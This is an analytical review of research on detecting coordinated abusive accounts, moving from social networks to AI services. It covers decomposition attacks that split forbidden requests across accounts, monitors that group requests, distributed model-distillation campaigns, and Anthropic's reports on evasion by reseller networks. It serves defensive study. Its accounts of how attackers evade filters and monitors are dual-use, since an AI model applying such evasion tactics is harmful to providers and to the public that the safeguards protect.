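An attacker decides how many friend requests a fake account sends, but has little control over how many its friends send. *Deep Entity Classification* (Xu, Goossen and colleagues, 2021) describes a Facebook system built on this difference. It classifies an account using the people, groups, devices and internet addresses connected to it, and whatever is connected to those in turn. For example, a feature might be the average age of the friends' accounts, or might describe other accounts registered from the same address. The system samples up to 50 neighbours for each such feature and summarises them with statistics such as averages and percentiles, which gives more than 20,000 features per account.

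The designers left out the account's own features. In one experiment, a spam detector came to rely mainly on whether a user had posted a link, and it flagged almost everyone who had. A spammer who worked this out could put the address in a picture instead. The designers also removed the user's age, gender and country. Attackers prefer to give fake accounts a young age, so the system might otherwise have learned to treat young people as suspicious.

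The system used so many features that it needed more training examples than Facebook's reviewers could label. One model therefore trained on more than 30 million rough labels from user reports, simple rules and known attacks, and condensed the features into 32 numbers. A second model then learned to judge accounts from those numbers, using 240,000 labels from human reviewers.

Xu and colleagues tested the system on 60,000 accounts that had already passed Facebook's earlier checks, and compared it with a model that used only the account's own behaviour. The behavioural model couldn't reach 95% precision at any setting, while the system reached it with a recall of 50%. Only part of this gain came from the connections, since a version that used the same features but lacked the second stage of training had a recall of 22% at that precision.

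Half of the test accounts were abusive, which makes precision look higher than it would be if abuse were rarer. At the tested setting, the system would flag about 2.6% of innocent accounts, so if only 5% of accounts were abusive, about half of its flags would be wrong. Facebook presumably chose a stricter setting for live use, where reviewers confirmed at least 97% of flagged accounts as abusive throughout a month of checks.

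Over that month, abusive accounts averaged 3.8% of active accounts, and Xu and colleagues estimated that the share would have been 5.2% without the system, a reduction of 27%. They got the higher figure by adding the accounts the system had removed to those that remained. This assumes that no other defence would have caught the removed accounts and that attackers did not open new ones to replace them. If either assumption is wrong, the true reduction was smaller.

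The system seemed hard to evade. Attackers had adapted to some earlier Facebook detectors within hours, but the company had no reports of this after it introduced the new one. The system worked less well on accounts with few connections, and staff found its decisions hard to explain. Abusers could also befriend an innocent person to make that person look guilty. The designers thought this would take many accepted friend requests, and Facebook let flagged users pass a challenge or ask for human review.

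### Account history compared with text

Testing the claim about combining signals requires comparing text, other signals and the two together on the same accounts, which none of these studies does. *Account-history features for social bot detection* (Katyal, 2026) makes this comparison on 2,432 Twitter accounts, 43% of them bots (accounts run by software). The history detector used 24 features, such as account age, posts per day, follower counts and whether the profile was complete. The text detector used 12, including the length of the user's biography and the number of links and hashtags in a single post.

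Katyal scored the detectors by AUC, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen bot as more suspicious than a randomly chosen human. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector 1. Averaged over five divisions of the data, history alone scored 0.977, text alone 0.830 and the combination 0.981. A separate test on 730 of the accounts gives the errors behind such scores:

| Detector | AUC | Humans wrongly flagged, of 416 | Bots missed, of 314 | AUC after the harsher text test |
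|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.842 | 54 | 101 | 0.466 |
| History only | 0.981 | 14 | 37 | 0.981 |
| Both | 0.984 | 9 | 32 | 0.978 |

Adding text to history barely improves the detector's AUC. It did reduce the number of humans wrongly flagged from 14 to 9. At those rates, a service with a million honest users would wrongly flag about 22,000 of them instead of 34,000. But a difference of five people in one small test could easily be chance.

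The last column comes from an experiment on bots that write like people. Katyal presents it as a simulation of an attacker with a language model, but the experiment used no language model. In the milder version, fixed rules removed surplus links, hashtags, mentions, capitals and punctuation from the bots' posts, and the text detector's AUC fell from 0.842 to 0.785. In the harsher version, Katyal replaced the bots' text measurements with values typical of humans. The text detector then did worse than guessing, and the faked text signal made the combined detector slightly worse than history alone.

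The history detector scored the same in both versions because none of its features depends on what a post contains. The experiment shows how much a detector loses by relying on surface features of text, but it doesn't test the history detector against an operator who also buys old accounts, which sellers of Twitter accounts were already offering in 2012.

The comparison also puts text at a disadvantage, because it used only a bio and one post, and counted hashtags rather than analysing meaning. It may also overstate how well history works, since telling a celebrity from a bot is easier than telling an ordinary new user from a bot. The data date from 2017 and 2018, when Twitter's verified badge mostly went to well-known people and organisations. Of the human accounts, 46% had the badge, compared with only about 1% of the bots.

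Such problems are common in this field. Hays, Schutzman and colleagues (2023), in *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets*, found that a single yes-or-no question could classify the accounts in one popular Twitter dataset with 98% accuracy because of how earlier researchers had collected them. Detectors did poorly on datasets they hadn't been trained on, even when they had been trained on several others. Katyal's only check on a second dataset used 100 unlabeled accounts, so it couldn't measure accuracy. Katyal's study is reasonable evidence that account history can be very informative, but history alone and the combination may not perform so similarly on other accounts.

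### Repeated text on X

Text can also link accounts when many of them post the same words. Ichikawa, Sugano and colleagues (2026), in *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential*, used this method to study accounts on X (formerly Twitter) that wrote mainly in Chinese but appeared among posts that X had classified as Japanese, from May 2024 to March 2026. A wording counted as coordinated if more than three accounts had posted it and at least one of them had posted it more than three times. An account counted as coordinated if such wordings made up at least half of its posts.

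This simple rule picked out 734,173 accounts. They mostly posted money offers, good wishes, everyday remarks and meaningless fragments, and political claims made up 0.038% of their output. Their histories also looked suspicious. The median account's last post came less than two days after its first, and the median gap between one account's creation and the next was 8.9 seconds. If their creators had opened them at random times over the 23 months, the median gap would have been closer to a minute.

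X had suspended 96.79% of these accounts by the time the researchers checked, compared with 22.0% of a sample of the other Chinese-language accounts. This suggests that the rule mostly found accounts that X also considered abusive. The 97% figure can't be applied to coordinated accounts in general, because the rule finds only the crudest ones and misses any operator who varies the wording, for instance with a language model. X doesn't publish its reasons for individual suspensions. Some suspensions may have come late, since the coordinated accounts had produced about 495 million posts in all.

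The suspension rate also varied with what the accounts mostly posted. X had suspended all of the accounts that mainly made political claims, but only 91.2% of those that mainly posted material labelled illegal. About 41% of the reactions to posts in the illegal category came from outside the Chinese-language population, an unusually high share. But a language model had assigned the categories, and it was not very reliable on this one. Of 45 texts that it had labelled illegal and on which two human coders agreed, the coders confirmed only 14 and moved the other 31 to sexual solicitation. The gap between categories is therefore weak evidence that X is more lenient towards illegal material.

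### What carries over to AI services

The login version of SynchroTrap should be the easiest to apply to AI services, because it needs only accounts, times and IP addresses, which AI companies already record. Cao and colleagues expected the approach to work for web email and online shops as well as social networks. An AI company could also use a device or payment card as the shared object. Sign-up fingerprints like those of the Twitter account sellers should also work until sellers change their software.

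Methods that depend on friends and followers lose much more when applied to AI services. Eight of the 12 most heavily weighted features in Katyal's combined detector counted friends, followers, list memberships or likes, and a chatbot account has none of these. Facebook's system could still use devices and addresses, but it was already weaker on accounts with few connections, and many honest AI customers have one laptop, one card and no visible link to anyone else. An attacker can also replace a card or an address much more easily than they can change who their friends are friends with, so the resistance to evasion that Facebook reported might not carry over to AI services.

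People who receive spam on a social network can report it, and Facebook trained its system partly on such reports. But when someone asks a chatbot for a phishing email, the victim receives it somewhere else and usually doesn't know which company's model wrote it. An AI company therefore gets fewer labels from outside and must rely more on its own classifiers and reviewers, or on patterns in the queries, which researchers have tested separately. Outsiders can't supply the missing labels, because a study like Ichikawa and colleagues' of public posts would require access to other people's private chats.

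The signals also mean something different for AI services. Katyal's detector was designed to detect software posing as people, whereas automated use of an AI model through an API key is often legitimate. Two honest customers who rent servers from the same cloud provider and run their programs on the hour could match each other repeatedly.

Businesses with many accounts would cause the most trouble. Suppose 300 employees of an insurance company share one office address, and each logs in to a chatbot between 8:45 and 9:15 on five working days. Every pair of accounts matches on all five logins, so its similarity is 5 / (5 + 5 − 5) = 1, higher than that of any pair in the SynchroTrap example. The group also has more than 200 accounts, and Facebook found that almost every account in groups that large was malicious. A reseller with 300 accounts behind one address could produce the same pattern.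 To tell the two apart, an analyst would need to know who pays for the accounts, how they were verified, and perhaps what the users are asking.

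## Experiments on misuse spread across many requests and accounts

A person with a forbidden goal can sometimes reach it through many small questions that are hard to judge individually, because a student or an engineer might ask each one for ordinary reasons. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) tested how badly filters do against this kind of misuse and whether a record of each user's requests helps.

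### A record of each user's most suspicious requests

The researchers first needed tasks that cautious models refuse, since nobody has to split up a task that a model will do when asked. They had a language model write thousands of questions on biology and computer security. They kept a question only if cautious models refused it, weak models got it wrong, and several strong models with fewer restrictions agreed on the answer. About 1% met all three conditions, leaving 50 questions on biology and 15 on security.

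A weak model then broke these questions into smaller ones that sounded harmless. For comparison, the researchers also broke up questions that models normally answer. A filter had to tell the pieces of a forbidden task from the pieces of a permitted one.

Llama-Guard-3-8B, an openly available filter, had an AUC of 0.60, little better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. It scored 0.71 on jailbreaks, prompts worded to trick a model into answering a forbidden question directly. Extra training on examples of each kind raised the scores to 0.76 and 0.89, respectively.

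Training is unlikely to close the gap, because an abuser and an honest user can send the same request word for word.

Brown and colleagues therefore built a system that judges users rather than single requests. It scores how suspicious each request is and keeps each user's 30 highest-scoring ones, in order. When a new request arrives, a language model reads this record and decides whether the user looks harmful. If so, the system refuses that user's later requests.

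Keeping a user's most suspicious requests works better than keeping the most recent ones. Suppose a user sent three suspicious questions in January and has asked for two hundred recipes since. A record of the last 30 requests would contain only recipes, but a record of the most suspicious requests would still include the three questions.

The gain depended heavily on the model used to read the record. With Llama-3-70B, AUC rose from 0.71 for single requests to 0.86 for users. With the smaller Llama-Guard, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79, despite that model's extra training. Connecting 30 requests into a pattern is harder than labelling one, so a stronger current model might gain more.

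Precision was still low. When the researchers set the system to catch 90% of abusive users, only 13–19% of flagged users were abusive. Blocking every flagged user would have affected between four and seven innocent people for every abuser, so such a flag is better used to send a case to a reviewer than to block someone.

However, the record's precision stayed in that range whether one in ten of an abuser's requests was harmful or one in 4,000, while the single-request filter's precision fell from 16% to almost nothing as harmful requests became rarer. The comparison somewhat favors the record, because the filter's precision appears to be measured over flagged requests and the record's over flagged users, and harmful requests are much rarer than harmful users.

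The record is useful only if the company knows which requests came from the same person. If one person uses ten accounts, the system keeps ten records, and perhaps none contains enough to raise concern. A shared API key causes the opposite error: if a homework app sends every pupil's questions through one key, the system would collect the 30 oddest questions across all the pupils and judge them as one person's work.

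Brown and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes a stable identity. They argue that opening new accounts takes money and effort and may itself create a pattern that the company can detect. They also suggest that AI companies could use banks' existing identity checks to establish account provenance. So although the method analyses only text, it still depends on infrastructure signals to determine which texts to analyse together.

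### Grouping similar requests from different accounts

If a company can't be sure which accounts belong to one person, it can look for related requests across all accounts. Several of the same researchers built a monitor that does this, described in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026). They tested it on AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by running programs and using tools.

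The monitor first uses an ordinary filter to give each request a suspicion score. It then converts the conversation into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts on similar subjects close together, and compares it with the centres of existing groups. The conversation joins the nearest group or, if none is close enough, starts a new one. When a request scores high or a group contains enough moderately suspicious conversations from different sessions, a language model reads the most suspicious conversations together and decides whether to refuse the request.

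Comparing each conversation with a limited number of group centres takes much less computation than comparing it with every earlier conversation. The monitor added almost no delay to about 99% of requests.

The researchers hid attack conversations among ordinary ones and compared the monitor with a filter that reads one conversation at a time. They counted a campaign as caught if the monitor refused at least one of its harmful requests.

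| Ordinary conversations per attack conversation | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Ordinary conversations with a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One conversation at a time | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Grouped across accounts | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | One conversation at a time | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Grouped across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |

Grouping helped at both levels of ordinary traffic, though both monitors did worse when attacks were rarer. To catch 85% of campaigns at the higher traffic level, the grouping monitor had to interrupt 4.3% of ordinary conversations, compared with 9.0% for the filter. In the slowest cases, it intervened after about 25 harmful steps, compared with 37 for the filter.

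A refusal rate of 1.47% across 27,200 ordinary conversations means about 400 were wrongly interrupted. If refusals were spread evenly, a customer who had 50 conversations in a month would have about an even chance of at least one refusal that month. In practice, refusals would probably fall mostly on programmers and security staff. The "attacks" in the test were puzzles from security competitions. The researchers treated these puzzles as forbidden for the test, but many honest people solve them for practice.

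Six testers then spent two months attacking successive versions of the monitor, and the researchers used the results to improve it. To their surprise, the monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because testers reused variants of the same prompt under different user names. The reused wording linked the accounts, much as repeated posts did on X.

The model that makes the final decision receives the text, a suspicion score and a label for each session, but no payment or device records. It can detect that five sessions contain related requests, but it can't check whether the same card paid for them. Brown and colleagues did not test how much that information would help. It might help a good deal, because people who make similar requests often have no connection beyond a shared job or exam.

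### Finding accounts that ask about the same things

Those coincidental similarities are the main subject of *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026). Khilar, an independent researcher, studied illicit distillation, in which every question may be harmless and the abuse consists of collecting the answers. Khilar assumes that an operator has spread the questions over many accounts and that the company has failed to link the accounts by network address, payment or device, so the only remaining evidence is what the accounts ask.

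The ordinary traffic came from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Khilar designed the monitor using about a million user messages sent from 98,331 IP addresses between April 2023 and April 2024. Each address, which WildChat publishes only in scrambled form, served as a rough substitute for an account.

Khilar then replaced 50 ordinary accounts in each test week with 50 colluding ones. Together, the colluding accounts sent about 1,640 questions a week, many from collections that researchers use to train models in mathematics or programming. This was about 33 questions per account, similar to a typical user that week, so counting each account's requests would not have exposed them.

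The monitor turns each question into an embedding and combines each account's embeddings into a fingerprint of several hundred numbers. It then measures how far the fingerprint deviates from the previous four weeks of ordinary traffic, so that an account doesn't stand out merely for asking about something popular.

The monitor then looks for accounts that deviate in the same direction. A simplified example with two subjects shows the idea:

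| Account | Maths questions above normal | Chemistry questions above normal |
|---|---|---|
| A | 16 | 2 |
| B | 8 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 30 |

B deviates half as much as A but in the same proportions, so their similarity is 1, the maximum. C is a chemistry student whose similarity to A is only about 0.12. C has the largest deviation of the three, so a method that gave weight to size would rank C first. Khilar's most dependable version, called hollowed selection, ignores size and selects the group of accounts whose directions are most similar.

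Finally, the monitor measures how concentrated that group's questions are by broad subject and by near-identical wording. The group's score is the natural logarithm of the ratio of subject concentration to wording concentration. If a group's questions are 40 times as concentrated by subject as unrelated questions would be, but only twice as concentrated by wording, the score is ln(40/2), about 3.0. Questions from a class that pastes in the same homework sheet might be 40 times as concentrated by subject and 30 times by wording, which gives a score of about 0.3.

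In practice, the monitor detects groups of accounts that concentrate on a subject other users seldom ask about, whatever their reason. Khilar chose this score on the theory that distillation questions share a subject but rarely repeat, but found that the theory was wrong. Adding exact repeats to a campaign lowered detection only from 79% to 73%, and questions written by people were easier to catch than the machine-generated ones the score was meant for.

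### Setting the alarm

To interpret a group's score, the company needs to know how high ordinary groups score. Khilar set the threshold using whole past weeks, aiming for a false alarm in 1% of cases. Creating artificial "ordinary" weeks by shuffling users or questions doesn't work, because it breaks up the classes and work teams that cause false alarms. The company also has to update the threshold over time, since thresholds from early weeks gave false alarms in 12% of later ones.

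In *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, Liu, Guo and Dong (2026) compared batches of 1,500 incoming questions with past ordinary questions. Their statistic adds the average similarity among the new questions to the average among the old ones, then subtracts twice the average similarity between the two sets. If the three averages are 0.31, 0.30 and 0.30, the result is 0.01, which suggests that both sets came from the same kind of users. If they are 0.50, 0.30 and 0.32, the result is 0.16, and the new batch looks different.

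This detector caught every batch that came entirely from a distillation campaign, 94% of batches in which a tenth of the questions did, and 59% when the share was a twentieth. It raised false alarms on only 0.3% of ordinary batches, but those batches came from the same datasets as the ordinary questions used for comparison. When Khilar ran a version of the test on real weekly traffic with a target false-alarm rate of 1%, the actual rate was 11.6%. Liu and colleagues had tested the detector against random variation among similar questions, but a company's users also change their interests from month to month.

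The data from past weeks also has to be free of abuse, or the monitor will learn to treat a campaign as normal. Khilar recommends keeping frozen copies of older data alongside the recent data and checking whether thresholds drift.

### Campaigns compared with groups of ordinary users

Every week, a monitor that looks for coordination will find it among ordinary users, such as students with the same deadline or a company whose scripts send similar prompts from several accounts. Khilar's central idea is that a campaign is visible only if it stands out more than that week's most coordinated group of ordinary users.

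For a 1% false alarm rate, the company takes the highest score of any ordinary group in each week and sets the alarm at the level that only 1% of those weekly highs exceed. That level depends entirely on the company's honest customers, so two companies facing the same campaign could get different results because one has more customers who work in teams.

This limit can be severe. Suppose that in a fifth of all weeks, some group of honest users asks questions indistinguishable from a campaign's. A monitor that catches the campaign with probability *p* must also fire with probability *p* in the weeks when the honest group is present, so its false alarm rate is at least *p*/5. If the false alarm rate must stay within 1%, *p* can't exceed 5%. In general, if such a group appears with probability π and the company allows a false alarm rate of α, no monitor can detect the campaign with probability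 greater than α/π.

The limit is most serious for resellers, because their accounts pass on real customers' questions. If a reseller's accounts look just like ordinary ones, no monitor that reads only questions can distinguish them. Khilar did not simulate resellers. Some may be easier to notice, for instance if one account mixes many customers' conversations.

If some difference remains, the company can detect the campaign by accumulating small amounts of evidence over weeks. Halving the difference, by the relevant statistical measure, roughly doubles the time to detection. Even an obvious campaign took about three weeks to detect under a rule that limited the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 1%.

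The amount of ordinary coordination also changes over time. Khilar measured it by comparing real weeks with weeks in which questions had been shuffled among accounts. The strongest shared pattern among ordinary accounts was 1.14 times as strong as chance would produce in the design period and 2.22 times in the later test period, so a company that measured it only once would soon have the wrong figure.

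### What the monitor caught

For the final test, Khilar froze the design and ran it once on 17 later weeks, from May to September 2024, that had not been used to build it. Three versions of the monitor caught simple maths campaigns in 86–100% of those weeks, with about 2% false alarms. In the design period, methods that examined one account at a time had caught 1% or less of such campaigns. The questions were the same, so the improvement came from comparing accounts.

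Hollowed selection did best. It caught every simple campaign and, depending on the setup, 50–96% of campaigns whose accounts also sent ordinary questions.

These figures deserve to be taken seriously because Khilar wrote down 184 predictions before running the experiments and published the results of all of them, including the 74 that failed. But 17 weeks is a small sample. By Khilar's calculation, even 24 weeks without a false alarm would be compatible with a true false-alarm rate of about 12%.

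At a 2% false alarm rate, a company that ran one test a week would have about one false alarm a year. A true alarm would give it a short list of accounts to investigate first. In the design period, 94–100% of the accounts that one version of the test flagged were colluding, but the list included only 12–31% of the campaign, about 6 to 15 of its 50 accounts.

Campaigns on a narrow subject were much easier to catch than broad ones. In the design period, the same version caught 93% of maths campaigns, 62% of programming campaigns and 1% of campaigns that used a general mixture of instructions, which is no better than the false alarm rate.

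The monitor also can't distinguish copying a model from testing one. Companies often test a model on a standard set of problems, sometimes from several accounts. In Khilar's simulations, honest groups doing this with school maths problems set off the alarm in 79–80% of weeks, as often as distillation did. Account provenance could settle many of these cases, as it could for office accounts that log in together.

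A monitor may still limit the damage from campaigns it misses. Khilar trained a small model on the answers that different campaigns would have collected. An easily detected campaign raised the model's maths score by 10.4 percentage points, while the best campaign that escaped every detector raised it by 4.4. This suggests that attackers gain less when they avoid detection. But the difference is only about 24 problems in a test of 400, and the result comes from one small model.

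### When colluding accounts are rare

In all these weekly tests, colluding accounts made up 14–50% of the accounts that the monitor examined. The share would be far lower on a large service. For example, 50 colluding accounts among 100,000 would be 0.05%.

To study rarer campaigns, Khilar pooled accounts from different weeks into larger populations and kept the campaign at 50 accounts. The table gives the results for the version of the monitor without hollowed selection. The thresholds are idealised because Khilar set them knowing which test populations contained no campaign, which a real company wouldn't know.

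| Accounts in the population | Share colluding | Campaigns detected | True group scores above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 20% | 100% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 80% | 100% |
| 2,500 | 2% | 42% | 100% |
| 5,000 | 1% | 15% | 100% |
| 10,000 | 0.5% | 0% | 100% |

The last column shows that the real group of colluding accounts was above the threshold every time Khilar scored it. The monitor missed this group because it had picked out another one, usually ordinary users with a strong shared interest. The questions still contained the evidence, but the monitor could no longer identify which accounts to examine.

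A more thorough version scores up to 20 candidate groups instead of one. With idealised thresholds, it found 93–100% of simple campaigns in populations of up to 10,000. With thresholds that a company could set, it found 53–100% of campaigns, and its false alarm rate was at best 5% instead of the intended 1%. Khilar concluded that no detector in the study was usable when colluding accounts were 2.5% or less of the total.

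### Starting from accounts that other evidence has linked

Evidence from outside the conversations should help if the difficulty is knowing where to look. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that without a reliable way to link identities, none of the ten policies tested both stopped attacks and kept wrongful blocks within the set limit. Khilar tested a more hopeful case, in which a company has already linked part of a campaign and uses the questions to find the rest.

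A shared payment card might lead a security team to 15 accounts in a campaign of 50. To simulate this, Khilar gave the method 30% of a campaign's accounts, then added the 50 accounts whose questions deviated from normal in the direction most similar to theirs. In populations of 2,500 to 10,000 accounts, the resulting list contained 96–100% of the campaign.

Knowing some of a campaign's accounts narrows the search for the rest. Without any known accounts, the company has to compare about 50 million pairs among 10,000 accounts, and any group of honest users with a shared interest can outrank the campaign. Starting from 15 known accounts, it has only about 150,000 comparisons to make, and an honest group such as a chemistry class interferes only if its questions resemble those from the 15 accounts.

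Of the experiments described so far, this one comes closest to testing what happens when a company combines content and infrastructure signals. However, its results depend on idealised thresholds, as in the table above, and Khilar supplied the method with the campaign's size. A real investigator who has found 15 accounts doesn't know how many more remain.

The second condition affects innocent customers directly. Even in the experiment, if all 50 added accounts were new to the list, at least 15 must have been innocent, because only 35 colluding accounts were left to find. If the campaign had used 20 accounts, with six already known, at least 36 of the 50 would have been innocent. Reviewers would have to check each added account before banning it.

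The experiment also assumed that all the linked accounts belonged to the campaign, which linkage can't guarantee in practice. If three of the 15 accounts belonged to strangers on the same university network, the method might add other users who share those strangers' interests. Pooling accounts from different weeks probably also made the task easier, since such accounts share fewer deadlines and news events.

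The experiment also lacks a fair comparison to show how much linking accounts added. With equally idealised thresholds, the version that scores many groups already found nearly all the simple campaigns without linkage. Linkage might help most with realistic thresholds, where the monitors that read only questions failed, but Khilar did not measure that.

Khilar also proposed that a company could produce its own evidence that accounts are linked by slowing down a suspected group in randomly chosen weeks and watching whether similar work increased elsewhere. Because the weeks are random, a trend among ordinary users is unlikely to match them. In simulations, this test exposed every campaign that moved its work to other accounts, but in 82–98% of runs it also raised an alarm for honest teams that share a queue of work. The test took twelve weeks, and the company would also be slowing down any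 innocent customers in the group.

A company could test the value of linkage more directly on its own past cases. It could take an account network that investigators have confirmed, give the method 30% of the accounts, and count how many of the rest it finds and how many innocent customers it wrongly includes. The company would have to set the thresholds using data from earlier weeks and not give the method the size of the network. Repeating the test with no accounts revealed would provide the comparison that Khilar's experiment lacks.

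## Reports of account networks used to copy AI models

In 2026 Anthropic published two reports on illicit distillation of its Claude models. The campaigns resemble those that Khilar simulated, but Anthropic had payment details, internet addresses and the timing of requests as well as the questions.

Distillation is a standard method, and AI companies routinely use it to train small, cheap models on the answers of their own large ones. Anthropic complains that other companies trained models on Claude's answers without permission, on a large scale and through fraudulent accounts.

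### A prompt that looks harmless once

In February, Anthropic reported that hundreds of coordinated accounts had sent variations of similar prompts tens of thousands of times, all aimed at the same narrow skill. Anthropic's example prompt, which a market researcher could have written, tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and to support its insights with real data and "complete and transparent reasoning".

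If 300 accounts send 30,000 requests for data analysis between them, each account sends 100 on average. A reviewer who opens one account will see what a data analyst would send. A classifier that looks for malware or weapons won't flag the requests because none of them is dangerous, so someone has to compare the accounts to detect the abuse.

The prompts are repetitive because developers want many examples of a skill in a consistent form to teach it to a model, and a template is an easy way to get them. They also want more answers than one account can collect without reaching its limits or attracting attention. Anthropic therefore looks for heavy traffic on a few subjects, repetitive prompts, and content that would be especially useful for training. But a shop that writes 10,000 product descriptions from one template also produces heavy, repetitive traffic, so Anthropic needs to know who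 is behind the accounts too.

### The February 2026 disclosure

Anthropic attributed more than 16 million exchanges, each a request and its answer, to three Chinese AI companies using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot and more than 150,000 to DeepSeek.

The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, but the campaigns differed widely. Moonshot used "hundreds" of accounts. If that means fewer than 1,000, each averaged more than 3,400 exchanges.

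The companies got access through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. Resellers replace accounts as Anthropic bans them. They also spread their accounts across Anthropic's own service and the cloud companies that offer Claude. A cloud company may hold sign-up and payment records that Anthropic lacks.

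### Linking the accounts and finding their purpose

Anthropic connected the accounts mostly through infrastructure signals. It gave the most detail about DeepSeek's campaign, the smallest of the three, in which accounts shared payment methods, showed identical traffic patterns and sent requests at coordinated times. Anthropic interpreted this as load balancing, or spreading work over many accounts so that none of them slows down, fails or stands out. Facebook's SynchroTrap used the same kind of coordinated timing as a signal.

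To identify the operators, Anthropic compared internet addresses and examined request metadata, the technical details that accompany a request's text. It traced the metadata to particular researchers at DeepSeek and matched it to the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. For MiniMax, Anthropic also compared the timing of the campaign with the company's public product plans. In some cases, other companies had seen the same operators on their own services.

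Anthropic doesn't say which details it matched, presumably because operators would then hide them. This makes it hard for outsiders to judge how likely a false match was.

The evidence of the accounts' purpose came from their prompts. In some, DeepSeek asked Claude to grade answers against a marking scheme. Developers can use such grading to score a model's attempts during training. In others, DeepSeek asked for politically safe versions of questions about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic thought DeepSeek probably wanted these to train its own models to steer away from censored subjects. Few ordinary customers would need either kind of response in bulk. Moonshot's and MiniMax's prompts were probably less distinctive, because they were largely about programming and the use of software tools, which honest customers often ask about too.

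Links between accounts and the text of prompts would each have been much weaker evidence alone. Links can't distinguish a campaign from honest users who share an office, and the text of a prompt rarely identifies the sender.

When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Many honest customers also try a new model on its first day, so a quick switch by one account is weak evidence of abuse, but it means more when a large group of accounts already linked by other evidence switches together. Anthropic caught this campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training.

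### Alibaba's two pools of accounts

Anthropic's next large case involved Alibaba, the Chinese technology company that makes the Qwen models. Anthropic wrote to two US senators on 10 June, saying that operators linked to Alibaba had used some 25,000 fake accounts to make about 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June, according to *Alibaba Faces Allegations of Stealing AI Capabilities from Anthropic* (2026).

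Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, compared with 28.8 million in the letter. Even if all the exchanges in the letter fell within those three months, at least 122 million were new. Either Alibaba sent more than two million a day after 5 June, or Anthropic linked earlier traffic that it had missed. Anthropic doesn't explain the difference. The reported size of a campaign depends on both how much traffic the operator sends and how well the company links accounts.

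The first of Alibaba's two main pools had nearly 5,000 accounts, and whoever set them up had tried to keep them from being linked. They used residential proxies, which route traffic through home internet connections, so the accounts didn't share an office IP address. They registered with disposable email addresses and paid with virtual cards, whose numbers are easy to replace.

Anthropic banned the pool, but Alibaba kept its access to Claude by quickly moving its traffic to the second one. Some accounts in that second pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, a Chinese electronics company, which suggests that one reseller network was serving several customers. Account sellers also recovered quickly after Twitter acted against them, and were delivering many working accounts again within two weeks.

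### How much each account sent

Anthropic gives enough figures for four of the campaigns in the September report to estimate how busy each account was.

| Campaign | Exchanges or requests | Accounts | Period | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, at its peak | nearly 3 million | more than 3,500 | 1 day | up to about 860 |
| Zhipu, one part of its campaign | 770,609 | 273 | 10 days | about 280 |
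| Xiaomi | more than 400,000 | more than 1,500 | 20 days | about 13 |
| Moonshot, forwarded requests | almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 days | about 6 |

A daily limit of 500 requests per account would have interfered with Alibaba's campaign at its peak but probably would not have affected the other three. It would also have stopped some honest programmers, whose software can send hundreds of requests in a working day. A limit low enough to affect Moonshot's accounts would make Claude useless to almost everyone.

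Moonshot's requests were also unusual because people using its Kimi chatbot had written them. According to Anthropic, Moonshot secretly forwarded the requests to Claude, showed its customers the answers as if Kimi had written them, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. The questions therefore arrived at an ordinary rate, and apart from any leftover mention of Kimi, the text of a single conversation may have contained little to reveal the operation. Khilar showed that a monitor reading only questions can't succeed in a similar case, so links between the accounts would have been especially valuable.

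Reading the forwarded requests also exposed data from people who had never signed up with Anthropic. One Kimi user, an engineer at a large Chinese state-owned company, had included internal code and working login credentials. An investigator who opens a reseller's account to determine its purpose may see a lot of similar material.

Two other companies obtained model outputs by less familiar routes. SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, bought transcripts of conversations with Claude from data vendors, who had got them from intermediaries such as third-party apps. SenseTime needed no accounts of its own for that data, so Anthropic had none to link. MiniMax set up a reseller through a shell company that didn't disclose the connection. The reseller offered models from Anthropic and OpenAI but no Chinese models, not even MiniMax's. Anthropic inferred that MiniMax had built the service to collect answers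 from other companies' models. That inference rests on who owned the reseller and what it sold. Neither a content classifier nor a login record would show those facts.

### Attributing accounts to an organisation before acting

Banning individual accounts is ineffective when they are easy to replace. If a reseller opens 100 accounts a day and Anthropic bans 100 a day, the network stays the same size. Each ban may also give the reseller a hint about what Anthropic noticed.

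Anthropic tries to identify the organisation behind a set of suspicious accounts so that it can act against all the accounts together. It first uses metadata and irregular activity to find accounts that belong to reseller networks. Once investigators have identified the organisation, they can also look for the same patterns of behaviour in its next group of accounts and warn other AI companies about it.

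The copying continues while the provider waits. At Alibaba's peak rate of nearly 3 million exchanges a day, a week's delay would allow about 20 million more, which exceeds the total for all three companies in the February report. Acting early gives the network's operator less material but may leave most of the network in place. Anthropic hasn't published figures that would show how to weigh these effects.

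Shared account networks make attribution harder. An account that carries requests from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Xiaomi doesn't belong to any one of them, so investigators have to attribute the requests rather than the account. Some other users of such a network may be breaking the access rules only to use a chatbot that Anthropic doesn't sell in their country, not to copy the model.

A wrong decision about an organisation could also shut out hundreds of employees at once, rather than a single customer. The case for attributing first therefore depends on investigators using the extra time to check the links as well as to find more.

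### Identity checks, classifiers and product changes

Attribution takes time, so Anthropic also uses defences that can work before it is complete, such as identity checks on accounts. If there are signs that someone is reselling Claude or using it from an unsupported country such as China, Russia or Iran, Anthropic can require proof of identity, and it bans accounts that fail to provide it.

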